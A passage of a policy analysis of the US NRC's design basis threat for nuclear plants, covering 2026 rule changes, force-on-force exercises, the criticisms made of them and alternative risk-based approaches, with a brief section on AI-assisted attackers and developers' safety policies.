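The NRC can therefore respond to a change in the threat in several ways. It can send licensees an advisory, which passes on information quickly, issue an order that imposes new duties on particular licensees, as it did in 2003, or update its withheld guidance. Changing the public text takes a rulemaking. The quicker methods are the least visible to outsiders, and the NRC says that most of its threat analysis is not public. The attack that licensees prepare for may therefore have changed since 2007, even though the regulation still describes the attacker in the same way.

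### The position in late 2026

The latest round of changes began on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The new reactor security rules were to "reduce unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks.

Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reports that the NRC dropped three planned rules in February 2026, citing the change in priorities under the executive order as one reason. The rules, one of which dated from December 2007, would have improved the security of spent fuel and of a deep underground repository. In April the NRC proposed to reduce the burden of its security rules for the more dangerous radioactive sources. Its *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) stated that the agency had considered the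 current threat environment and that security rules should be proportionate to it.

In the largest proposal, from June 2026, the NRC would keep the description of the attackers in § 73.1 but change what licensees must do about them. "High assurance" would become "reasonable assurance" throughout the physical protection rules. The NRC argues that this would not lower the standard, because the commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean much the same in practice and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. The NRC would also drop the requirement for at least ten armed responders at a reactor, and each licensee would work out how many it needs to meet the DBT. A licensee could rely on the police or other outside responders, but would need the commissioners' approval to rely on them entirely.

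A more fundamental change would exempt a licensee from most of the main reactor security rule if it can show that its reactor has no "achievable target sets", without counting on guards, alarms or any action by its staff. The NRC defines a target set as a minimum combination of equipment, structures and operator actions whose loss would probably release more than a specified dose of radiation. A target set is achievable if the attackers in the DBT could disable it and the staff could not then prevent the release. Some separate requirements, including those on cybersecurity, would still apply to exempt licensees. The proposal is intended mainly for new reactor designs with built-in safety features.

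For such a plant, the DBT would help decide whether the licensee needs an armed defence at all, so an error in the DBT would matter more. At an ordinary plant, guards prepared for a slightly weaker attacker than the real one might still slow the attacker down until help arrived. A plant that had passed the new test might have no guards, and it might no longer pass if the NRC later strengthened the DBT.

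Under the proposal, a spent fuel store that chose security suited to its own risk would no longer have to defend against the DBT. The NRC justifies this on the grounds that fuel in sturdy dry casks with no reactor nearby poses less risk.

The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and staff fatigue, would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the NRC's announcement that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objected that the changes would let plant owners dramatically weaken their defences and were meant to save them money.

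Both sides mainly discuss the defence. The proposal does not argue that attackers have become weaker since 2007, and most of its savings come from giving licensees more freedom in how they meet the same threat. However, it describes the DBT as focused on "threats posed by non-state actors", and gives this as a reason to relax some restrictions on handling security information electronically. In 2007 the NRC said the DBT did not focus on who the attackers were or who sponsored them.

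The comment period closed on 27 July 2026. At the end of October the NRC finalised a separate rule that lets companies support licence applications with data from government reactor programmes. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described it as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the executive order, so the security proposal was apparently still pending. If the NRC adopts its proposed timetable, the rule on security will take effect 30 days after publication and licensees will have 180 days to comply. In the meantime, the NRC is giving lower priority to orders and other general actions that might affect the timetable. It used orders to strengthen the DBTs in 2003, and it does not say in the notice that it would hold back an urgent one.

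### Drones and AI-assisted attackers

The IAEA already tells states to consider drones when they assess the threat. The NRC's June proposal also covers drones in its rules on reporting suspicious activity, where it would replace "aircraft" with crewed and uncrewed "aviation-related assets". The NRC says this is meant to make reporting to the aviation authorities more flexible. The change would not add drones to the attackers' equipment in the DBT.

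Work on AI is at an earlier stage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises workshops that the forum, an industry body for AI developers, held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts from both fields discussed whether advanced AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility. They saw AI mainly as an "accelerant" of existing threats and identified three capabilities that might matter: piecing together scattered public information about a facility, helping to plan an attack, and deceiving the people who work there. The forum calls these findings preliminary. They are expert opinions about theoretical capabilities, and the workshops did not test any models.

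The three capabilities correspond to attributes that the IAEA already tells states to investigate, such as planning skills, knowledge of the target and the ability to trick staff. A threat assessment could therefore cover AI without a new category. Deciding how much to change the DBT would be harder. The attackers in the US rule already have military training, inside help and enough knowledge to pick out the equipment that matters. AI that helped less capable people plan an attack might bring more of them up to that level without making the specified attacker any stronger. Because a DBT describes what attackers can do and doesn't record how many such groups exist, it could remain unchanged while an attack became more likely.

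The forum also reports reasons why the effect may be smaller than in biology. The main obstacle for someone who wants a nuclear device is obtaining the material, which is behind physical barriers that a model's advice doesn't remove. The experts suggested that testing and strengthening the security of facilities may be more useful than concentrating on the knowledge AI models contain. They were more worried about public information. Nuclear operators have long been open about safety, and that openness was less risky when people had to request documents and combine them by hand.

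AI developers cannot easily design realistic tests because the relevant threats and vulnerabilities are often classified or otherwise restricted. The Frontier Model Forum wants nuclear experts to tell developers which threats are credible without revealing sensitive details, and developers to explain what their models can and cannot do. Nuclear regulators would need to know what the models can do to judge whether a DBT is out of date. If the NRC concluded that AI had made attackers better informed or better at computer attacks, it could probably change the withheld guidance without changing the public rule, § 73.1, which already covers knowledgeable attackers and cyber attack. The rule does not mention AI, but this is therefore only weak evidence that licensees are not preparing for it.

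## How are facilities tested against the specified attacker?

According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), a licensee sets out its defence against the DBT in a security plan, a contingency plan and a guard training plan. Inspectors then check whether the licensee follows them. Under the NRC's *Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July 2026, inspectors based at the plant review security operations every year, and specialists from regional offices sample areas such as access control, equipment and guard training. Cybersecurity inspections and force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers test the guards, take place every three years. The NRC expects the whole programme to take about 161 hours per plant per year, down from 287. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defended the reduction on the grounds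 that inspectors would concentrate on the activities most important to security instead of working through a list of separate requirements.

The latest public results, for 2025, are in the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Inspectors carried out 162 security inspections and made 64 findings, 41 of them about cybersecurity. The NRC rated all but two of the findings as having very low significance. There were 48 per cent fewer findings than in 2024, but this is weak evidence that security improved. The NRC held fewer inspections because of a six-week lapse in government funding, and in June 2025 it had told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items.

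### Interrupting an attack and stopping it

An inspector can confirm that the alarms work and that the guards shoot accurately without learning whether the whole defence would succeed. The guards have to reach the attackers in time and then defeat them. Textbooks on physical protection express this as a product of two probabilities:

P(defence succeeds) = P(guards interrupt the attack) × P(guards stop the attackers, given that they interrupt them)

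Guards interrupt an attack if they arrive before the attackers have finished. Whether they do depends on how early the alarms detect the attackers, how long the barriers delay them and how quickly the guards respond. Whether the guards then stop the attackers depends on their numbers, training and weapons. To use invented figures, guards who interrupt 90 per cent of attacks and win 80 per cent of the resulting fights would protect the plant 72 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). If they arrived in time for only half of all attacks, they would protect the plant only half the time even if they never lost a fight.

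Both probabilities depend on the attacker, since the same guards would do worse against a larger or better-equipped group.

The NRC does not report a probability for each plant, but its *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes the purpose of force-on-force exercises in similar terms. The licensee has to show that its guards can respond in time and in sufficient strength to "interdict and neutralize" the attackers in the DBT.

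### How a force-on-force exercise works

Since 2005, US law has required the NRC to evaluate security at least once every three years through exercises that simulate the DBT "to the maximum extent practicable". The law, as quoted in the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), also requires the agency to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. Before the September 11 attacks, the NRC inspected each plant this way about once every eight years.

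Inspectors spend two separate weeks at the plant, according to NRC background material for its commissioners. During the first, they tour the site, study the licensee's defence and use a model of the facility to work through possible attacks. They then choose the scenarios, with advice from serving members of the US special operations forces. The mock attackers turn each scenario into a detailed plan. Once the inspectors approve the plan, they pass it to the licensee so that it can prepare instructions for the exercise's controllers.

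The inspectors return two weeks later for the exercise. At a power reactor, the mock attackers try to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. At a Category I fuel facility, they may also try to steal nuclear material. Both sides use blank-firing weapons and laser equipment that registers hits. A second shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise, and controllers supervise everyone involved.

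The industry provides the mock attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, manages one team, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage another. Since 2019, other licensees have been able to propose their own teams for the NRC to approve. NRC inspectors and the special operations advisers oversee the teams, and the advisers also provide what the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* calls an "independent evaluation" of the mock attackers' performance.

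The number of exercises in each three-yearly inspection fell from three to two in 2014, and to one in January 2026. The NRC also observes one of the exercises that licensees run for themselves each year. In February 2026 its staff asked to return to two NRC exercises, held during a single visit, in place of the observation. They argued that a single exercise might end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only a narrow line of attack. The commissioners refused in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued that April. They also decided that the NRC would stop running exercises after the current cycle ends in 2028 and would then observe a single exercise run by the licensee.

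### What counts as a failure

The NRC judges an exercise by what happens to the target set that the mock attackers are trying to destroy. Its report for 2025 used four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened in the exercise | Number in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of the target set but not all of it | 1 |
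| Ineffective | The attackers "destroyed" the whole target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something unusual distorted the result too much for inspectors to judge it | 0 |

These 33 exercises took place during 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a Category I fuel facility. The two failures were about 6 per cent of the exercises. Bad weather prevented two more exercises, and the funding lapse prevented another. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year.

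Failures were once much more common. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that 27 of the 57 plants the NRC had tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers from simulating a meltdown. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because the NRC has since changed both the DBT and the exercises. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, agrees that plants have improved significantly but estimates that 5 to 10 per cent still fail each year.

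After a failure, the licensee has to correct the problem. According to an NRC (2013) blog post, inspectors stay at the site until temporary measures are in place. The agency then reviews the licensee's long-term solution. Until the 2026 changes, an ineffective exercise also led to a formal finding. All eight such findings since 2018 were rated "green", meaning very low security significance, even though the defence in an ineffective exercise did not protect its target. The NRC does not need to take further action on a green finding once the licensee has fixed the problem. More serious findings can lead to extra inspections or, at the extreme, an order to shut the plant down.

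The NRC is now dropping the labels, and a failed exercise will no longer count as a formal finding in itself. Licensees will still have to record and correct weaknesses, and inspectors will review the corrections. Jeremy Groom, the acting director of the NRC's reactor regulation office, said in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that the change would encourage both sides to think about what they could learn instead of who won. The NRC's staff acknowledged that it could also appear to make licensees less accountable.

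The NRC sends Congress a public version of its annual report and a non-public one with details of the findings and exercises. The public version gives totals but leaves out which plants failed, what went wrong and how the licensees corrected it, so that attackers cannot learn about a plant's vulnerabilities. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the two failures in 2025 happened at the same site. The staff expect to change the format of the report because inspectors will no longer decide a formal outcome, so future reports may not include even the annual number of failures.

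### How much does a successful exercise show?

Unlike in a real attack, the licensee knows the date of an exercise weeks ahead, and at least some of its staff see the scenario. Lyman reports that plants strengthened their security before the tests of the 1990s and that almost half failed anyway. Advance notice therefore doesn't guarantee success, but it makes a success weaker evidence of how the plant would perform on an ordinary day. The NRC says the gap between visits gives the licensee time to prepare the simulations and challenge unrealistic scenarios, and gives the mock attackers time to rehearse. It will extend the gap to three weeks in 2027 in response to outside feedback. For ordinary days, the NRC relies on its other inspections, including daily checks by the inspectors based at each plant.

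For safety, participants also cannot use live ammunition or real explosives, and controllers sometimes have to pause the action. The NRC still considers the exercises the most realistic evaluation possible "short of an actual attack", but its staff accepted that simulations and pauses can skew the guards' performance, and gave this as a reason not to treat a failed exercise as a violation. The same distortions could make a weak defence look successful, so good results should also be treated with caution.

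The exercises also cover only part of the DBT. Under the new procedure, a scoring system will limit how many of the DBT's features a scenario can combine. The industry has been developing the system, which resembles one the Department of Energy uses, and the NRC will evaluate it before adopting it. The NRC also plans to stop using exercises to test some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. Its staff argue that the limit will keep scenarios realistic and reasonable for private guards to face, and that other inspections can cover the omitted tactics. They concede that people might conclude exercises no longer test the full DBT.

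Even without these limits, one or two exercises are a small sample. The imaginary plant above, with a 72 per cent chance of stopping an attack, would win two independent exercises about half the time (0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.52), so a record of success is compatible with a substantial chance of failure. NRC inspectors choose scenarios that probe possible weaknesses, which makes each exercise more informative than a random attack would be. They still find deficiencies at plants that have already had several inspections and exercises, including problems not apparent from the written plans. For example, they have advised licensees on how guards can avoid shooting one another.

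A successful exercise is also little evidence that a plant could stop an attacker stronger than the DBT. The NRC does not present the exercises as proof that a plant is secure. Its 2012 *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* describes them as the main way to evaluate and improve a plant's security programme, and as "not pass/fail inspections". This is a reasonable description of what a few exercises can do, although until 2026 the agency treated an ineffective exercise as a failure of the licensee's defence.

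Critics are most concerned about independence. To limit conflicts of interest in its exercises, the NRC has used a mock attack force independent of the plant, supplied standard laser equipment, and written the scenarios itself. The attack force is only partly independent, because the trade association and plant owners manage the teams. The NRC responds that its inspectors and the special operations advisers watch for conflicts of interest and check that the mock attackers are properly prepared.

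The 2026 changes weaken the third arrangement. A licensee can now write the detailed scenario itself, after the NRC selects the target, the general line of attack and the features of the DBT to test. The NRC must still approve the scenario. Groom argued that licensees would make the scenarios more realistic because they know their facilities better than the NRC does.

The change planned for after 2028 goes much further, since none of the three arrangements currently applies to the exercises that licensees run themselves. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked the NRC to stop running exercises, but the agency's staff had not recommended it. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026), Lyman compared the planned exercises to professional wrestling and said that the potential conflicts of interest would violate the NRC's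 mandate from Congress. The law requires that the NRC "shall conduct" the evaluations, which supports this objection, but the agency may decide what steps against conflicts of interest are "necessary and appropriate". The commissioners have told the staff to look for unintended consequences of giving up the NRC's equipment and mock attackers, and to adjust oversight promptly if licensees' performance declines significantly. The staff have until June 2028 to present a transition plan.

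## What are the main criticisms, and how do regulators answer them?

Some critics of the US DBT say its specified attacker is too weak because the NRC considers what guards can handle as well as what attackers can do. Others say that a fixed attacker, however strong, is a poor guide to security spending. The NRC has publicly answered most of these criticisms, but several of its answers depend on documents it withholds.

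### Threats or budgets?

The NRC limits the DBT to what private guards can "reasonably" be expected to defeat, and critics suspect that the real limit is what the industry can afford. The best evidence comes from *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's auditors had access to withheld documents and traced how the NRC had strengthened the DBT in April 2003.

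Reviewers found the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process "generally logical and well defined". The commission's threat staff began developing a screening method in 1999. They first set aside any weapon or tactic that the design basis threat already covers, or that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each one that remains, they consider who has used it, how often, and how easy it is to obtain. They also consider whether it was used in a stable country or a war zone, and whether the target was as well guarded as a nuclear plant.

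In January 2003 the staff sent a draft DBT to licensees, government agencies and the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute. The institute objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to an insider who joins in the violence. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped some of the weapons, but kept one that the institute had opposed. They also kept the violent insider, although the institute estimated that the extra personnel would cost each site $5 million a year.

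The five-member commission that heads the NRC made the final decision. It removed two more weapons, including the one the staff had kept despite the institute's objection, and reduced the weight each attacker could carry. It also accepted that a plant could make a violent insider less likely through background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations.

NRC officials told GAO's auditors that the staff's changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. GAO concluded that the process had nevertheless created the "appearance" of industry influence, because the staff collected objections while they were still assessing the threat and made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, speaking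 for the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said GAO's report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" on the NRC, which GAO had raised only as a possibility. The staff's stated reason for reducing the size of the bomb, that attackers had rarely used larger ones, was at least partly about attackers. They might have chosen the same size without the institute's comments, but this is hard to know because they were assessing the threat and collecting objections at the same time.

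GAO accepted that the commissioners were entitled to decide what private guards could reasonably face, but found that they had no agreed criteria for deciding this. One commissioner thought the two weapons were typical of an "enemy of the United States", against whom plants have no duty to defend. Another agreed that attackers had become more likely to use them, but wanted the staff to study whether guards could reasonably be expected to cope. A third voted to keep both weapons and told the auditors he considered defence against one of them affordable. The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for removing the weapons.

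Cost is a legal issue as well as a political one. In *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), a later challenge to the DBT, the Ninth Circuit explained that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what "adequate protection" of the public requires, but may do so when it demands more than that. In 1994 the NRC described the new vehicle bomb requirement as going beyond adequate protection, which allowed it to weigh costs against benefits. In 2007 it said that the revised DBT did define adequate protection and that it had set the limits without considering cost, based on its threat assessments, its experience and the law on guards' weapons. It acknowledged, however, that it might consider the relative cost of different ways to comply when writing its withheld guidance. GAO's account of the 2003 vote suggests that at least one commissioner considered affordability, but it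 doesn't show that cost decided the outcome.

A comparison with another agency also suggests that policy was the reason for the missing weapons. The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons complex, has its own DBT for radiological sabotage. GAO found that both agencies used similar intelligence on the size of terrorist groups and similar analyses of past vehicle bombs. But the department's DBT included several weapons that the NRC's did not, and NRC staff had considered some of these and removed them while drafting.

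The NRC told GAO that it had combined the two stages in 2003 only to act quickly after the September 11 attacks, and that it had gone back to assessing the threat first. It rejected detailed criteria for the commissioners because these would restrict their discretion, and it said their voting records already explained their decisions. GAO answered that it was asking only for general criteria. GAO later marked both recommendations as implemented. For the first, GAO reported that another branch now does the initial evaluation of outside comments, and that the threat branch deals with them only after giving senior managers its own assessment. For the second, GAO cited the 2007 rule. But in that rule the NRC again argued against "detailed, prescriptive criteria" and did not say how it would weigh the factors that make a threat unreasonable to defend against, so the public still has no test for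 what is "reasonable".

Some sites lacked the land to put barriers far enough from the plant to withstand the larger vehicle bomb in the staff's earlier draft. One commissioner had proposed keeping that bomb in the DBT and exempting those sites, which would have had to defend against a smaller one. The DBT would then have kept the staff's original estimate of the threat, and the exemptions would have recorded where defences fell short of it. The majority instead chose the smaller bomb for all sites, which left no record of those shortfalls in the DBT.

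### Why the NRC left out aircraft

About 820 of the 919 comments on the 2007 rule supported "beamhenge" or a similar barrier. Beamhenge was a proposed shield of steel beams and cables that would stand some distance from a plant's important buildings and protect them from an airliner. Commenters also asked for no-fly zones and anti-aircraft weapons at each plant. The September 11 hijackings were an obvious precedent, and the planners of those attacks had originally considered nuclear plants as targets.

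The NRC rejected all three ideas. It regarded anti-aircraft missiles as the military's job. It also objected that a company would have little time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, and that firing could harm people living nearby. The NRC preferred to rely on aviation security to prevent an attack, citing reinforced cockpit doors, more air marshals and better passenger screening. If prevention failed, plants would rely on the damage-limiting measures that the NRC had ordered in 2002 and added to in June 2006.

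These arguments are stronger against missiles than against beamhenge, which is a fixed structure that a private company could own. The NRC had made a similar distinction in 1994, when the industry argued that the 1967 rule on enemy attacks excused plants from defending against vehicle bombs. The NRC replied that building a vehicle barrier was far more practical than stopping a missile. Its case against beamhenge therefore depended mainly on its claim that existing measures for limiting damage were sufficient.

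To support that claim, the NRC cited detailed engineering studies of a limited number of plants, which found that an aircraft was unlikely both to damage the reactor core and to release enough radioactivity to affect public health. They also found that staff would have time to carry out the required measures even if there were a release. Other studies after September 11, which the Ninth Circuit summarised, found that nuclear facilities were not designed to withstand a large airliner and that a crash could, at worst, lead to a meltdown. The two sets of findings are compatible because a meltdown would require several separate failures. The studies the NRC cited were not public, as the Congressional Research Service noted, so outsiders cannot check how the NRC judged the likelihood of those failures.

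In 2009 the NRC introduced a stricter rule for new reactors. Their designers must assess the impact of a large commercial aircraft and show that the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact. They must also show that the spent fuel would stay cooled or its pool would stay intact. The NRC first proposed to exempt designs it had already certified, but the commissioners voted three to one to include them.

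Existing reactors did not have to meet this standard. Kirkham and Kuperman (2013), in the University of Texas working paper *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, argued that the NRC's position was inconsistent, because if aircraft attack is plausible enough to affect the design of new plants, it belongs in the DBT for old ones. The NRC described the new rule as a margin of safety beyond adequate protection, so it could legally consider cost. Strengthening a reactor's design is much easier than rebuilding a reactor that is already running. The NRC's position is consistent if existing plants are adequately protected without the extra margin, but the evidence for that includes the unpublished studies.

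The consumer group Public Citizen, the Californian campaign group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and the state of New York challenged the 2007 rule in court, with California's support. They argued that leaving out aircraft was arbitrary and unlawful, and that the NRC should have studied the environmental risk of an air attack. In its brief, Public Citizen also objected to basing the DBT on what private guards can reasonably be expected to defend against.

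The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the challenge on 24 July 2009, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. According to Courthouse News, the court accepted the NRC's view that security forces cannot be expected to engage every threat.

The ruling was about the NRC's legal discretion. The judges could not replace the agency's judgement with their own, and could overturn its decision only on narrow grounds, for example if it had ignored an important part of the problem or given an explanation that contradicted the evidence. Congress had required the NRC to consider attacks from the air but had not required it to include them in the DBT, and earlier courts had held that adequate protection allows some risk. The ruling therefore legally supports the NRC's decision to leave aircraft out of the DBT, but it is not evidence that a plant would survive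 a crash.

### Secrecy and public scrutiny

The public rulemaking of 2005 to 2007 followed a dispute about secrecy. Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace had sued the NRC for revising the DBT without the legally required public procedure. The case became moot when the agency agreed to follow that procedure.

The new rule did not end the dispute. Several commenters said the NRC could now change the real requirements through its withheld guidance without telling the public. The industry, which had seen the guidance, wanted the NRC to make it formally part of the rule so that licensees would have a say in any changes. The NRC answered that the law let it revise guidance without public comment, and that making the guidance part of the rule could expose it to disclosure.

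The case for withholding some of this information is strong, because an attacker who knew the assumed size of the attacking force would know how large a force a plant might not be ready for. But secrecy also makes the NRC's claims less persuasive. GAO observed that secrecy had made it hard for the agency to ease public concern about whether the DBT was strong enough.

Keeping part of the DBT classified can also hide important decisions. In January 2009, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, NRC staff proposed giving the attackers in the classified part more capabilities. The commissioners split two to two, with one seat vacant, so the proposal failed. The public rule would not have shown that the staff had wanted a stronger attacker.

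GAO's review is an example of scrutiny without full disclosure. Its auditors read the commissioners' voting records and interviewed three of the four who had taken part in the 2003 decision. They wrote a classified report and a public version without the Safeguards Information. Readers of the public version can learn that the commissioners overruled the staff on two weapons and gave no collective reason, but not how many attackers a plant must be prepared for. This kind of review requires the public to trust the auditors, and GAO began this one only after a congressional subcommittee requested it. The review still revealed much more about the quality of the NRC's decisions than the NRC's public rule did.

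### What a fixed line leaves out

Kirkham and Kuperman trace some of the DBT's weaknesses to its origins in reactor safety. Early safety engineers concentrated on the "design basis accident", a severe accident that a plant had to withstand, which drew attention away from less dramatic but more likely ones. Engineers later added probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each kind of accident will occur. The DBT did not develop this way. It either includes a weapon or tactic or leaves it out, and a licensee must prepare as fully for an unlikely attack as for a likely one.

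Kirkham and Kuperman cite some critics who think DBTs lead to overspending on the most severe attacks. Other critics complain that the NRC's DBT is too weak. These complaints are compatible, because an agency could specify an attacker weaker than the strongest credible one and still give too little attention to a more common threat, such as theft by a single employee.

A DBT also provides little information about what would happen if the attackers were slightly stronger. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself was "essentially limited" to attacks similar to the DBT. At one force-on-force exercise its auditors watched, some guards left their assigned outer positions once they had accounted for as many attackers as the DBT specified, because they assumed there were no more. After the NRC criticised the defence, the licensee spent $37 million on improvements in six months and did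 well in a second inspection.

The NRC may be right that guards would lose effectiveness only gradually against a stronger attacker, but guards who rely on knowing how many attackers to expect could fail more suddenly. An exercise against a stronger attacker would help settle the question. By 2006 the NRC had approved such exercises, but only for licensees that volunteered and had already clearly won their first two exercises, so the results would have been least informative about the plants with the weakest defences.

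Another criticism is that the DBT depends too much on past attacks. To decide how many attackers to specify, the NRC analysed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones. It also looked at attacks on protected facilities and at terrorist training manuals. GAO reported that most of the attacks took place outside the United States and that there was very little intelligence specifically about nuclear plants. Intelligence and police officials had no information contradicting the NRC's number, but they stressed the uncertainty.

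The analysts also had to make assumptions about attacks that had not happened. They considered a larger group of attackers but decided against it, partly because they assumed the authorities would be more likely to discover a larger group before it attacked. Kirkham and Kuperman note that a similar assumption had kept the assumed number of attackers low before September 2001, when nineteen hijackers prepared their attack and no one stopped them. The staff also recommended against including attackers who enter a plant from the air, because they had found that attackers rarely used this tactic against fixed sites.

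The NRC responds that it also studies tactics that potential attackers have only discussed or trained for. This gives it some chance of anticipating a new kind of attack, but only if attackers leave evidence of their plans. The IAEA goes further and advises considering credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, but this leaves officials with less evidence for deciding what is credible.

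### Could a regulator use risk instead?

A risk-based approach would start from an estimate for each possible attack:

risk = P(attack) × P(attack succeeds, given that it happens) × harm if it succeeds

A regulator could then spend money where it would reduce the total risk most, instead of bringing every site up to a fixed standard. Safety engineers do something similar for accidents. They can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of many similar pumps, and a weak backup doesn't make the pump more likely to fail. But attackers look for weaknesses, so if a regulator strengthens one site, they may choose another, and P(attack) changes with the defences. Researchers who favour a game-theory approach criticise the DBT for ignoring this.

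One proposal is to model the attacker as someone who picks the target with the highest expected payoff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to an attacker at site A and 50 at site B, and that an attack has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at A and a 60 per cent chance at B. The expected payoffs are 20 at A (0.2 × 100) and 30 at B (0.6 × 50), so the attacker chooses B, even though A is the more valuable target. The defender should strengthen B first, until the chance of success there falls to 40 per cent and both sites offer a payoff of 20. After that, strengthening only one site would make the other the more attractive target. A regulator that always gave priority to the site with the worst possible consequences would have spent the money on A.

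Kirkham and Kuperman examined game theory and other alternatives to the DBT for the University of Texas's Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project, as part of a wider study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They doubted that game theory would do better in practice, because a government would have to estimate how much an attacker values each target, which is subjective and varies between groups. It would also have to compare nuclear plants with every other possible target and coordinate the security budgets of many agencies.

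The models also usually assume that attackers know how well each target is defended. Kirkham and Kuperman say, however, that Al Qaeda dropped the idea of flying an aircraft into a nuclear plant because it wrongly believed that the airspace was restricted and the aircraft would be shot down. More realistic models can allow for such mistakes, but their results are then a less precise guide to where to spend money.

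The first term in the equation, the probability of an attack, may be the hardest to estimate. Kirkham and Kuperman quote one scholar who put the chance of a terrorist group acquiring a nuclear weapon at far below one in a million. Another, writing in 2008, estimated a 50 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within a decade. The two estimates are of different events, but that explains only part of the gap.

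Serious attacks on nuclear sites are so rare that experience does little to settle such disagreements. If attacks in a country happened at random, once every twenty years on average, there would still be about a 37 per cent chance of a twenty-year period without any (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37). Two decades without an attack are therefore compatible with either a substantial risk or a tiny one. The rate can also change when a new group forms or an old one changes its aims, which makes even a long record less useful. Officials can set a DBT without publishing a probability, but they still roughly judge likelihood when they decide which attackers to leave out.

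Another proposal, made by Kondratov and Steinhausler and discussed by Kirkham and Kuperman, is to have three levels of DBT, because some countries cannot afford to defend against the strongest credible attacker. The top level would cover the strongest credible attacker other than a state, the middle level would be the most that a country could afford, and the lowest would be a minimum set by an international body. If a company could not afford the chosen level, the government would pay the difference. This would be more honest than pretending that a cheaper DBT describes the real threat. Kirkham and Kuperman objected that different levels could show attackers which countries were easiest to attack, and that nuclear terrorism anywhere could have global consequences. They supported efforts to make employees more alert to security, but only in addition to physical defences.

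They criticised both the DBT and the alternatives, but recommended keeping the DBT and making it the same for all US facilities where an attack could be catastrophic. They argued that the government knows too little about attackers' preferences and the relative consequences of different attacks to justify specifying a weaker attacker for some of these sites. The NRC could still divide the threat into a part that the licensee must defeat and a larger part that the government must handle. Officials would describe the threat first and then decide who should handle it, as in the commissioner's proposal for the vehicle bomb.

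Kirkham and Kuperman's case for separating these decisions is stronger than their case for a uniform DBT. Their claim that government forces often fail to fill the gap left by private guards relies heavily on advocacy groups and press reports. A uniform standard could also waste money if some sites are less attractive or less dangerous. Officials at both the NRC and the Department of Energy told GAO that they specify a stronger attacker where the consequences would be greater. The NRC also thought that stealing a weapon would take more capable attackers than sabotage would. Kirkham and Kuperman replied that a group might use its full strength even against an easier target. They also cite a narrower recommendation that GAO made in 2007, for a common DBT at both agencies' sites that hold Category I material. The case for uniformity is clearest at those sites, because a thief could do the same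 harm with material taken from either agency's sites.

The Department of Energy has also had difficulty keeping cost from influencing its DBT. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, it revised the DBT four times between 2003 and 2008, then renamed it the Graded Security Protection policy. Citing a 2010 GAO report, they say the last version reportedly specified a smaller and less capable attacker for sites with weapons-usable material. The Project on Government Oversight claimed that the department made the change after several sites could not meet the earlier standard and did not want to pay to do so. The public cannot compare the two versions in detail, so it is unclear how much of the change reflected a new view of the threat. If the group was right, cost can weaken a DBT even at government-owned sites, where no private company has to pay.

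## How do AI developers and governments describe the misuser today?

In the nuclear DBT, a regulator describes the attacker that licensees must be ready for, whereas AI developers mostly choose the attacker themselves. Zhang extracted every description of an attacker from the frontier safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The survey covered cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

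### What the policies contain

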